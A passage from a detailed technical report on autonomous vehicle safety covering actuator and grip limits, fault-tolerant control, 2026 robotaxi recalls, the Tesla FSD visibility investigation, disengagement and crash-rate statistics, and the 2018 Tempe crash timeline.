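Khalajiolyaie's results come from a mathematical model in which every vehicle is automated and connected, not from tests on vehicles. In a real car, the effect would depend on whether message checking and driving share a processor. Designers could reserve computing power for the car's own sensors and drop messages the car has no time to check, but it would then miss some genuine warnings.

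## Actuator experiments: when the vehicle does not do what was commanded

A car that receives only genuine signals and plans a sensible path can still fail to follow it. Its brakes, steering and tyres respond differently as the weather, the load and the condition of the parts change, and often the first sign of a different response is that the car has left the planned path.

| What changes | Effect on the motion | When it shows |
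|---|---|---|
| Tyre grip | Limits braking and cornering together | Mostly close to the limit |
| Hot or worn brakes | The same command produces less force | In long or repeated braking |
| Steering delay | The car turns late | In every bend, more so at speed |
| Steering rate limit | The wheels turn too slowly | In a sudden swerve |
| Heavier load | The same force slows the car less | In hard braking |
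| Failed motor or brake | Less force, and often a pull to one side | As soon as the car uses it |

A constant delay is the easiest of these to correct. *A nonlinear dead-time compensation method for path tracking control* (2025) simulates a car at 11.1 m/s whose commands take effect 0.27 seconds late, in addition to the steering's own lag. The car travels 3 metres in that time. If a bend with a radius of 27 metres began abruptly, steering 3 metres late would put the car about 17 centimetres off its line and 6 degrees off its heading. Software that knows the delay can predict where the car will be when the command takes effect, and steer for that position. *Drifting in the Future* (Werner, Heintzenberg and colleagues, 2026) used such a predictor in a real production sports car with actuator delays above 250 milliseconds. The car held controlled drifts and stayed within 1.1 metres of its path.

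A sudden loss of force is harder to predict. In August 2026 the US road-safety regulator was investigating electronic brake boosters in about 1.16 million vehicles after 745 reports of failure, according to Potter's *1.16 Million Vehicles Now Under Probe For GM Brake Failure*. Nearly all of these vehicles have a driver who can press the pedal harder, but the list also includes the Cruise Origin, a driverless shuttle. A vehicle without a driver needs a second source of braking force. Brakes can also act late. FleetOwner's *Recall Roundup* describes a truck recall in which valves and hoses of the wrong size could delay the rear brakes.

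### The friction limit

On a level road, a car can accelerate in any direction by at most μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and g is 9.81 m/s². Braking and steering share this limit:

√(a_x² + a_y²) ≤ μg

Here a_x is the braking deceleration and a_y is the sideways acceleration, which is v²/r in a bend of radius r at speed v. Engineers call this limit the friction circle. The table uses typical values of μ from *Traction Adaptive Motion Planning and Control at The Limits of Handling* (Svensson, Bujarbaruah and colleagues, 2020). The example is a car that enters a 50-metre-radius bend at 15 m/s (54 km/h), which alone requires 4.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration.

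| Road | μ | Total limit (m/s²) | Left for braking in the bend (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.8 | 7.8 | 6.4 |
| Wet | 0.5 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Snow | 0.3 | 2.9 | None; the car slides outwards |

Grip is 38% lower on the wet road than on the dry one, but the braking available in the bend is 70% lower. Braking also reduces the grip available for steering, and a car braking at the limit has none left to steer around an obstacle.

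A car can brake only as hard as the lower of two limits, one set by its brakes and the other by the road's grip, so the effects of weak brakes and a slippery road do not simply add up. Worn brakes limited to 6 m/s² reduce the car's maximum deceleration by almost 2 m/s² on the dry road and not at all on the wet one. The fault may therefore go unnoticed in rain and appear only when the road dries. A heavy load does not change the friction limit, μg, but the brakes must produce more force to reach it.

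### Planning with the wrong grip

Svensson and colleagues used an 8.35-tonne Volvo truck on test tracks to study what happens when a planner relies on the wrong grip value. One version of the planner had the true value and used up to 90% of the available grip, while the other relied on a fixed value.

| Test | True μ | Fixed μ | Result with fixed value | Result with true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
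| Bend at 8 m/s | 0.2 | 0.8 | Slid across the opposing lane and stopped 15 m outside its own | Slowed to 5.5 m/s and completed the bend |
| Obstacle 20 m ahead at 8 m/s | 0.2 | 0.8 | Cleared it, lost control and stopped 7 m outside the lane | Cleared it under control |
| Obstacle 15 m ahead at 15 m/s | 0.8 | 0.4 | Hit it at 13.9 m/s | Cleared it |

In the first two tests, one wrong number led the fixed planner to command more force than the tyres could deliver. The truck fell further and further behind the plan until the planner disengaged and the truck braked fully. The aggressive plan gained no time, since the truck moved sideways almost equally fast with both planners for the first two seconds of the second test.

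The third test shows that underestimating grip is not always safe. The truck drove at 10 m/s on a high-grip surface, and obstacles appeared 11 to 13 metres ahead in 40 different positions. It avoided 11 of the 40 when the planner used the true grip value of 0.8, but only 6 when the planner assumed 0.6 and 4 when it assumed 0.4. However, the truck started at the same speed each time, and a vehicle that assumed low grip throughout a journey would probably have been driving more slowly when the obstacle appeared.

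The researchers had measured the grip in advance and stored it in a map of the track. Their results are good evidence that knowing the grip prevents accidents, but they do not show that a car can determine the grip in time.

### How a skid misleads the sensors

Errors also pass from the car's motion back to its estimates. Localisation uses wheel speeds, but under hard braking the wheels turn too slowly to match the car's speed. If they turn 20% too slowly, a car travelling at 20 m/s measures its speed as 16 m/s. At the 6 m/s² deceleration used in the earlier stopping-distance example, the software would calculate a braking distance of 21 metres instead of 33. A tracker using the same speed would estimate that a parked car ahead was reversing towards the moving one at 4 m/s. Motion sensors and satellite positions reduce such errors, but the correction has to arrive during the manoeuvre.

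Hard braking also tips the car forwards. Suppose a camera is 1.4 metres above the road and the software estimates an object's distance from how far below the horizon it meets the ground. If the nose dips by one degree and the software does not correct for it, an obstacle 30 metres away appears to be 48 metres away. The car might then ease off the brakes, which would level the camera and make the obstacle suddenly appear closer.

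Svensson and colleagues' truck had high-precision satellite positioning, so their tests would hardly have revealed errors of this kind. *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* (Zhou, Chang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related error. The paper's software estimates grip using a formula that relates a tyre's force to its slip, the difference between the wheel's speed and the car's. Once the tyre slides, the measurements no longer fit the formula, and further learning would give the planner a wrong limit. A monitor therefore stops the learning when more slip no longer adds enough force, and gradually lowers the estimated grip.

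### Why grip is hard to know in time

A car often can't detect low grip until it brakes or turns hard, because a lightly loaded tyre behaves much the same on dry and wet roads. *Fusion of Heterogeneous Friction Estimates for Traction Adaptive Motion Planning and Control* (2021) simulates a car that can estimate grip only while its tyres are using more than half of it. The car reached a slippery bend with an old grip estimate of 0.8. It corrected the estimate as soon as it began to turn, but still slid into the opposing lane. When it had an estimate of the grip ahead, which a camera might supply, it slowed down before the bend.

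Hariharan, Basiri and Singh (2026), in *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals*, tried to detect slippery roads during steady driving, using only sensors that production cars can carry. They recorded about 20 hours on dry or damp roads and 10 hours on snow or ice, mostly on public roads. Their better method correctly classified 92% of the slippery samples and 98% of the others. If only 1% of driving were on snow or ice, about two-thirds of its slippery-road detections would be false.

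These figures are probably too favourable, since overlapping samples from the same drive could appear in both the training and the test data. The researchers also left out wet roads, which are more common than snow in many places. They smoothed the output over about three seconds to prevent flickering, and a car at 20 m/s travels 60 metres in that time. A vehicle can use a warning this slow to reduce its speed for the rest of a snowy journey, but the warning comes too late for a single patch of ice.

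A car could also learn from vehicles that passed earlier. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026) presents a map of grip along a simulated route, but predicts worse results in ordinary driving, where tyres rarely reach their limit. According to Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), the company's vehicles adjust their speed, acceleration and braking when they detect lower traction, and share weather data with the fleet in the same city. The company gives no figures for how early or accurately the vehicles detect lower traction. Shared data can go out of date quickly as ice forms or water rises, and Waymo has issued a recall over flooded roads.

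### Forecasting control with damaged actuators

Spare actuators partly determine what a car can still do after a failure. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes fail-safe cars, which stop, from fail-degraded cars, which continue with restrictions, and fail-operational cars, which keep full performance. A fail-degraded car must determine which manoeuvres it can still carry out.

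Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction of Motion Control Performance for an Automated Vehicle*, developed a forecast for this purpose. They simulated MOBILE, an electric research vehicle that can drive, brake and steer each of its four wheels separately. For each wheel, they reduced the available steering angle, steering speed and torque by random amounts, down to zero for a complete failure. The vehicle's controller received information about the faults and redistributed the work among the remaining actuators. For each of 20,000 lane changes at 30–50 km/h, they recorded the largest sideways deviation from the planned path.

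They then trained a neural network to predict a lower and an upper bound for this deviation from the road, the manoeuvre and the state of the actuators. Such bounds may be too narrow, so the researchers corrected them with conformal prediction, which turns past errors into bounds with a stated coverage (the share of cases in which the true value lies between them). For each of 2,000 cases that they had kept out of the training, this method calculates

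E = max(lower − y, y − upper)

where y is the true deviation. E is positive if y lies outside the bounds and negative if it lies inside. For 90% coverage, the method sorts the 2,000 values, takes the 1,801st smallest, Q, and moves both bounds outwards by Q (or inwards if Q is negative). On average, the corrected bounds then contain the deviation in at least 90% of new cases, however poor the network is. A poor network only makes them wider.

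| Desired coverage | 90% | 95% | 97.5% | 99% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved coverage | 88.4% | 93.7% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| Average distance between bounds | 9.9 cm | 10.2 cm | 10.7 cm | 16.0 cm | 19.3 cm |

The shortfall at 90% could be due to chance, because the guarantee is an average over many possible sets of calibration and test cases. The guarantee also requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, which is a more serious limitation. The simulation used good grip throughout, left out sensor noise and assumed that the car had diagnosed its faults correctly. The guarantee therefore does not extend to a wet road or to a fault the car has misidentified. Most cars also steer only their front wheels, so they have far less spare capacity than MOBILE.

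The choice of coverage can determine the car's mode. In one example, a stopped vehicle blocks the lane, and one of MOBILE's front wheels can steer through only 2% of its normal range. The car has 41 centimetres of free space on each side. At 95% coverage, the upper bound on the deviation is 24 centimetres, so the lane change is acceptable. At 99% it is 53 centimetres, so the car has to stop behind the obstacle, although the true deviation was 19 centimetres.

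Even the stricter bound was sometimes too low. In another example, with three damaged steering actuators, the true deviation was 27 centimetres, while the upper bound at 99% coverage was 18 centimetres. A 99% guarantee allows the bound to be too low in one case in a hundred, and these failures may be concentrated in the most difficult cases.

The same group found such a concentration in a later simulation study, *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (Reuter, Schubert and colleagues, 2026). Overall coverage was 90.8%, close to the 90% target, but it was only 84.8% on curvier lanes and 94.3% on straighter ones. Calibrating separately for curvier and straighter lanes brought coverage on both to between 90% and 91%. Reuter and colleagues did not report coverage separately for the most severely damaged vehicles, although their analysis linked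 severe steering faults to especially variable errors.

In their example, the car rejects any manoeuvre whose predicted deviation is too large for the available space. If it rejects all of them, it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre and stops in its lane. A gradual loss of steering can therefore remove the options one by one until only stopping remains. The forecast does not establish that the damaged car can stop safely.

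### Reserving room for error

Another approach is to leave room for tracking error in every plan. Many planners use model predictive control, which plans the next few seconds, carries out the beginning of the plan and then plans again. In the version that *Tube-Based Robust Control Strategy for Vision-Guided Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes, the planner works with tightened limits:

permitted plan = true limits ⊖ possible tracking error

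The symbol ⊖ means shrinking the limits on every side by the largest possible error. For example, a car 1.9 metres wide has 0.8 metres of space on each side when centred in a 3.5-metre lane. If it can stray up to 0.3 metres from its plan, the planned path must stay within 0.5 metres of the lane's centre. A second controller keeps the car within 0.3 metres of the plan, in a region called the "tube". The method guarantees that the car stays within the true limits if the assumed error is large enough to cover the real error and a permitted plan exists at the start.

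The reserve reduces performance. *Robust Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control for Autonomous Racing on Three-Dimensional Tracks* (2026) varies the tube over the planning period, so the car keeps away from the track edges and holds back some of its acceleration later in the plan. *Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis* (2026) argues that the reserve should affect driving only when uncertainty could push the car to a limit.

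Zhou and colleagues combined a reserve with their grip estimate and tested it on a simulated 2.4-kilometre track with patches of different grip. Three comparison planners had neither feature and assumed a fixed μ:

| Planner | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed μ of 1.0 (dry) | Crashed after 200 m |
| Fixed μ of 0.6 (wet) | Crashed after 262 m |
| Fixed μ of 0.3 (ice) | Finished in 202.7 s |
| Estimated μ, with reserve | Finished in 153.2 s |

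The permanently cautious planner was 32% slower. The experiment does not separate the benefit of the reserve from the benefit of estimating the grip, because the only planner that had either feature had both.

Its reserve was also a fixed force of about 1,390 newtons at the rear axle. The tyres there can transmit up to 12,400 newtons in the best conditions the design covers, but only about 1,590 in the worst. The reserve therefore takes 11% of the available force in the best conditions and 87% in the worst, which leaves the planner very little for braking or accelerating on the slipperiest roads.

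If the reserve exceeds the available space or force, no permitted plan exists. In the lane example, a possible error of 0.9 metres would cause this. The effect can be abrupt. *Horizon-Dependent Tube MPC for Spacecraft Rendezvous on Elliptical Orbits* (2026) reports that a tube controller kept a spacecraft within its limits in typical runs with light and medium disturbances. Under extreme disturbances, the controller often found no permitted plan and handed over to a simpler one, and the spacecraft typically overshot its limits by 1,960 metres. A controller with a fixed 100-metre reserve, but without the tube controller's guarantee, typically overshot them by half a metre.

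Designers of road vehicles have several ways to soften this transition. Zhou and colleagues lower the estimated grip gradually so that the limits do not tighten all at once, and their planner can exceed some limits, with a large penalty, when it would otherwise find no solution. Svensson and colleagues' planner generates new candidate paths in every cycle, in case a sudden change in grip has made the previous plan impossible. If the planner finds no solution in time, *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) suggests continuing with the rest of the previous plan or following a separately calculated path to a stop. The previous plan is a poor choice if the planner failed because the road has just become slippery.

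A stability controller can intervene after planning, including when a corrupted software command reaches the actuators. *Stability Control for Real World Testing in Autonomous Racing* (2026) found in simulation and experiments that such a controller made an autonomous racing car more robust to faulty commands, but helped little when the main controller was weak. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a method for failed actuators that plans a safe stop with limited steering torque. It also notes that most backup planners assume ideal fault detection and actuation. If the steering weakened undetected, such a planner would plan the emergency stop as if the steering still worked normally.

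## Fleet records: recalls, disengagements and crash rates

Experiments can reveal how a driving system might fail, but only records from vehicles in service show which failures happen on real roads. In the United States, a manufacturer that recalls vehicles over a safety defect must file a report with NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, giving its own account of what went wrong. A robotaxi recall rarely requires a garage visit, because the company owns the cars and can change their software or restrict where they drive. Waymo and Zoox left the field for the cause blank in their reports on floods, smoke and the first closed-lane incidents, so the failed stages in this table are partly inferences from what the cars did.

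| Recall in 2026 | Vehicles | What happened | Stage that failed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, flooded roads (May) | 3,791 | Car detected water and slowed, but drove on | Planning | Limits on when and where the cars drive |
| Waymo, closed motorway lanes (June) | 3,871 | Cars drove past closure signs and between cones | Perception, planning or both | New software and more remote help |
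| Zoox, heavy smoke (July) | 105 | Car entered a fire scene, then braked hard | Perception | New software |
| Waymo, closed motorway lanes (November) | 4,488 | Cars entered closed lanes again | Perception and planning | No motorway driving |

### Detecting a flood without stopping for it

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and continued at reduced speed. Perception had worked, but the planner should have stopped the car instead of slowing it.

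Slowing down gives a car more time to assess the water, but the car still has to stop if the doubt remains.

Waymo's cars made a similar mistake with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a car that slowed to 5 mph for a stopped bus in September 2025 and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm.

Waymo responded to the flood the same day by narrowing the ODD, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when flood risk was high. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May. Later that month, it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its robotaxis were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. SFist (2026) places a flood-related suspension about two weeks after the recall. The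 restrictions may have missed some floods because they depended on predicting where water would collect. They also applied only to faster roads, so they may not have covered some of the flooded streets.

### Closed lanes, and remedies that did not hold

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which Waymo cars in Phoenix did not recognise signs closing a motorway ramp and drove past them into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures.

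On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo said the system may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the motorway. If the priorities were wrong, the planner could still have chosen the closed lane even with better cone detection.

Twelve of these 13 events happened on two days. Cars with the same software tend to respond to the same signs in the same way, so an error at one site can recur each time another car arrives. For estimating how often the software fails at roadworks, the 13 events are therefore closer to three independent observations than to 13.

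Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo installed software that recognised construction zones better and gave them more priority. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Motorway driving began to resume on 25 June.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the problem returned, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo took steps to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars drove into coned-off lanes. The defect description Wilkins quotes covers both recognising and avoiding closed lanes.

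California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways on 11 November. The department's spokesperson cited two other incidents. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* dates them to 5 and 6 November. In the first, three cars entered a construction zone, and in the second, a car tried to get past police vehicles holding back traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then stopped driverless motorway trips in all its markets, the second such halt of the year. On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall over closed lanes and a separate one over police hand signals. By 30 November, the closed-lane recall still had no final remedy.

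The later incidents show that the June software had not solved the problem, and that restrictions introduced within hours or days can also be insufficient. The software may still have made incidents rarer per mile. The number of affected vehicles grew by 18% between the flood recall in May and the recalls in November, and nobody outside Waymo can calculate the rate without knowing how many motorway miles the vehicles drove.

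Waymo also recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 over school-bus violations, but most of the violations NHTSA is now examining happened after the company said it had deployed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A software change can correct the cases engineers have recorded and still fail in new ones where signs, cones or traffic are arranged differently.

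### Smoke, glare and late warnings

Zoox's recall followed a single event, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi entered a fire scene that was obscured by heavy smoke and not marked off with cones. The car then braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and reversed out with guidance from a remote worker. Zoox described the defect as a failure to detect and respond to heavy smoke in certain situations. The late, hard braking is an example of how poor sensing can lead to an abrupt change of mode, although the report does not explain what triggered the braking.

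Zoox strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires and released new software on 15 July. It found no other event of this kind in its records. A single event is weak evidence about frequency, because the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average is about 0.03 to 5.6 events over the same amount of driving, assuming events are random and independent. Nobody was hurt, but the car could have obstructed firefighters. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that a week before Zoox announced the recall, NHTSA's head had warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency workers.

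NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a supervised driver-assistance system, also centres on poor visibility. FSD uses only cameras to detect the road ahead, and its monitor should recognise when conditions such as glare or dust have degraded the cameras' view and warn the driver.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

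Here the main perception software and its monitor failed together. In a car with both cameras and radar, a monitor can check whether the radar detects a vehicle that is missing from the camera images. A camera-only system has to recognise the problem from the degraded images alone.

Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash and about seven months after the crash itself. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, but not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This implies that it would have made no difference to the other six.

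In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which Just Auto describes as a required step before the agency can pursue a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to NHTSA (2026), and the agency is examining six more crashes that may be related.

In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla how long its system takes to recognise reduced visibility after an obscurity comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after an alert it disengages. Suppose recognition and the alert take one second each, and the driver needs the 2.1 seconds that Gold and colleagues measured in their simulator. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the car travels 123 metres before the driver responds. It covers 63 of those metres after the alert, so if the alert comes only 60 metres from a stationary vehicle, the car reaches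 it before the driver has reacted.

NHTSA also requested Tesla's monthly mileage in each driving mode, which is needed to calculate a rate from the nine crashes. The crash count may be too low, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for crashes with FSD switched on.

### The opposite error

A car that reacts too readily is also dangerous. NHTSA investigated Zoox's vehicles from May 2024 to March 2025 because their sudden braking had led to rear-end collisions. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) found that the vehicles had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. All four involved a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or motorcyclist. In its recall, Zoox said the software might have been overcautious or have wrongly anticipated a collision. NHTSA closed the inquiry after Zoox presented data showing that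 a software update had resolved the problem.

Raising or lowering the braking threshold reduces one of the two errors but increases the other. Suppose the software gives every scene a danger score and brakes when the score exceeds a threshold. In clear air, harmless scenes score 0 on average and dangerous ones 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. In haze, dangerous scenes score only 2 on average because the sensors record less of the obstacle.

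| Visibility | Threshold | Dangerous scenes missed | Harmless scenes that trigger braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Clear | 1.0 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Haze | 1.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| Haze | 0.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% |

In clear air, lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 1.0 prevents about two-thirds of the misses but more than doubles the needless braking. In haze, the car misses almost a third of the dangerous scenes at the original threshold of 1.5. Lowering it to 0.5 brings misses back to their original clear-air level, but then the car brakes in almost a third of the harmless scenes. No threshold restores both figures, so the car needs a better way to tell dangerous scenes from harmless ones, such as another kind of sensor or more images.

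The right balance also depends on the traffic behind. Needless braking on an empty street delays the trip by a few seconds, but it can cause an injury when a motorcyclist is close behind. A car with reliable rear sensing could therefore brake more readily when nobody is following.

Zoox recalled its software first for braking too hard and then, 16 months later, for missing smoke. Nothing in the filings suggests that fixing the first error caused the second. But a regulator that looked only at rear-end collisions could encourage a change that makes the second kind of error more likely, and would not notice until a vehicle drove into smoke.

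### When a whole fleet stops

On 20 December 2025, a large power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco, and many Waymo robotaxis stopped in the streets. This could happen without a fault in any car. According to Waymo's account, published a few days later, the cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the power cut caused a surge of requests, and the resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to congestion.

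Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 80 a minute. On a normal day the cars send 20 a minute, and nobody waits long. If a power cut raises this to 130, the backlog grows by 50 requests every minute. After ten minutes, 500 cars are waiting and a new request takes more than six minutes to reach a worker.

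For a single car, requesting confirmation at an unfamiliar junction is cautious and does little harm. Across a fleet, the same rule lets one common cause stop hundreds of cars. Neither tests of individual cars nor a high average success rate at dark junctions would reveal this problem, because it depends on how many cars request confirmation at once. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This reduces requests but also removes some human checks, so the cars have to assess the junction better themselves.

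Stationary vehicles are a bigger problem during emergencies. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that bar automated vehicles from entering a restricted zone during a public-safety incident and require those already inside to leave. A car that has stopped inside the zone to wait for remote help cannot leave until someone responds.

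### What disengagements measure

Recalls describe a few failures in detail, while disengagement reports cover many more events in much less depth. A disengagement is a switch from automated driving to human control during a test, and companies that test in California must report theirs every year. The reports record when a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. Vehicles with testing permits covered more than 9 million miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026).

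In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2018), some of whom later helped build DriveFI, analysed the causes of 5,328 disengagements over about 1.1 million miles. They attributed 64% to the machine-learning system, which includes perception and planning. This fits the general expectation that interpreting a scene is harder than carrying out a steering command. However, they relied on the companies' short descriptions, and a report of "late braking" may not show whether the cause was a late detection or a bad prediction. The cars were also much less capable than today's, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

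The reports also distinguish disengagements by who started them. The system hands over control when its monitor detects a problem, while the driver takes over because they think the car is about to do something wrong or merely feel uneasy. A car with a poor monitor may therefore have few disengagements started by the system and many by the driver. If the driver is also inattentive, both numbers can be low when the car is most dangerous. The nine Tesla crashes are a warning of this, because a system that does not detect that it cannot see has nothing to trigger a handover.

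A takeover also hides what would have happened without it. DriveFI's experiments showed that later stages mask many errors, so some cars would have corrected themselves a moment later, while others would have crashed. Engineers can continue the drive in a simulator from the moment of the takeover, but the result depends on how realistically the simulated road users behave.

Different routes make the rates even harder to compare. Suppose company A does 90% of its testing on motorways and company B does 90% in cities:

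| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per disengagement, motorway | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| Miles per disengagement, city | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Disengagements per 100,000 miles overall | 9.5 | 36.4 |

Company B does better on both kinds of road, yet its overall rate is almost four times as high. Weather, time of day, speed and company policy can distort the comparison in the same way. For example, one manufacturer may tell its drivers to intervene at the first doubt, while another tells them to wait. A falling rate within one company is more informative, but only if the company keeps testing on similar routes under similar instructions. If it moves to harder streets as its software improves, its rate may not fall.

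Robotaxis without a safety driver have no direct equivalent of a disengagement, because nobody in the car can take over. Similar problems appear instead as requests for remote help, unplanned stops or traffic violations. California's new rules require broader data reporting, which could make some of these events visible.

### What an average crash rate can show

Crash rates measure harm directly and are the strongest evidence in favour of Waymo's system. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, Fortune reported in November 2026. Rivers cites a company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

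Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. If comparable human drivers had two injury crashes per million miles, they would have 540 in 270 million miles, and a fleet with 82% fewer would have about 97. Random variation in a count of 97 is typically about 10, far less than the gap of 443. The choice of human benchmark matters more than chance. If human drivers on the same streets, at the same times and in the same weather had only one injury crash per million miles, the fleet's 97 crashes would be a 64% reduction.

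A fleet's average crash rate reflects the whole chain from sensors to brakes, as well as the remote staff and the restrictions on where the cars drive. It measures the harm that remains after filters, feedback and other drivers' reactions have masked most errors. A low rate is therefore good evidence that errors seldom combine to cause an injury in the conditions the fleet usually meets. It does not show which stage is responsible for the safety or the remaining crashes.

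The average can also hide a dangerous combination of conditions. Suppose heavy rain, poor grip and a dirty sensor coincide in 0.1% of the fleet's driving, or 270,000 miles. If the cars had ten injury crashes per million miles in those conditions, five times the invented human rate of two, that would add fewer than three crashes to the total. The overall reduction would fall from 82% to 81.5%, which still rounds to 82%.

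A record with no crashes in those conditions would not be conclusive either. If independent events happen at a constant rate and none occurs in a given distance, the true rate is, with 95% confidence, below about three divided by that distance. For a type of crash that never happened in 270 million miles, the limit is one per 90 million miles. With no crashes in the 270,000 miles in which the bad conditions coincided, the limit would be one per 90,000 miles, or about 11 per million, so the record could not rule out a rate five times the human one.

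These limits are too favourable if failures cluster. Seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes on one day in May, so seven crashes could also happen on one day, and a fleet can drive for a long time without meeting the conditions that would cause them. The calculation also treats 270 million miles as the record of a single system, although Waymo kept changing its software. Miles driven before a change are only partial evidence about the new version.

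Crash rates also depend on which roads a company avoids. When Waymo keeps its cars off roads that may flood, it makes passengers safer but also removes difficult driving from the data. The crash rate can then improve even though the software has not become better at handling water. This is a legitimate way to run a safe service, but it makes the average crash rate unreliable for predicting what would happen if the company lifted the restriction or moved to a wetter city.

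A fleet can also have fewer ordinary crashes and still have new kinds. A Waymo spokesperson quoted by Wilkins credits the system with reducing crashes caused by human impairment, distraction or error. Software cannot be drunk or distracted by a phone, which could account for much of the 82%. This is little evidence that the software can cope with a closed lane, thick smoke or several weak components at once.

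The eleven closed-lane incidents of October and November caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have counted toward an injury-crash rate even if the analysis had covered those months. Whether such an error injures anyone depends partly on whether a worker happens to be standing behind the cones.

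## Crash reconstructions: following an error from stage to stage

Fleet records rarely show the order in which things went wrong. After a serious crash, investigators can sometimes recover that order from the car's logs and compare what was on the road with what the software detected, predicted and did. The public evidence on the three crashes below varies in detail. The record of the 2018 crash that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, shows second by second how the software classified her. The evidence on a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023 is a partly redacted technical analysis. The evidence on a Waymo crash in May 2026 is limited to press accounts of a short passage in a recall filing.

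### Tempe, 2018: a path the software never predicted

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental ADS was driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h), with a test operator in the driver's seat. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The timeline comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Most of the distances are estimated from the recorded speeds.

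| Time before impact | Distance | Classified as | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 107 m | Vehicle | None | Drives on |
| 5.2 s | 99 m | Unknown object | Stationary | Drives on |
| 4.2 s | 80 m | Vehicle | Stationary | Drives on |
| 3.9 s | 74 m | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Drives on |
| 3.8–2.7 s | 72–51 m | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane | Drives on |
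| 2.6 s | 49 m | Bicycle | Stationary | Drives on |
| 2.5 s | 47 m | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Drives on |
| 1.5 s | 28 m | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | 22 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppresses emergency braking |
| 0.2 s | 4 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gently |

The radar detected her 107 metres away, which left enough room to stop. The car in the earlier stopping example, travelling at almost the same speed, needed 43 metres.

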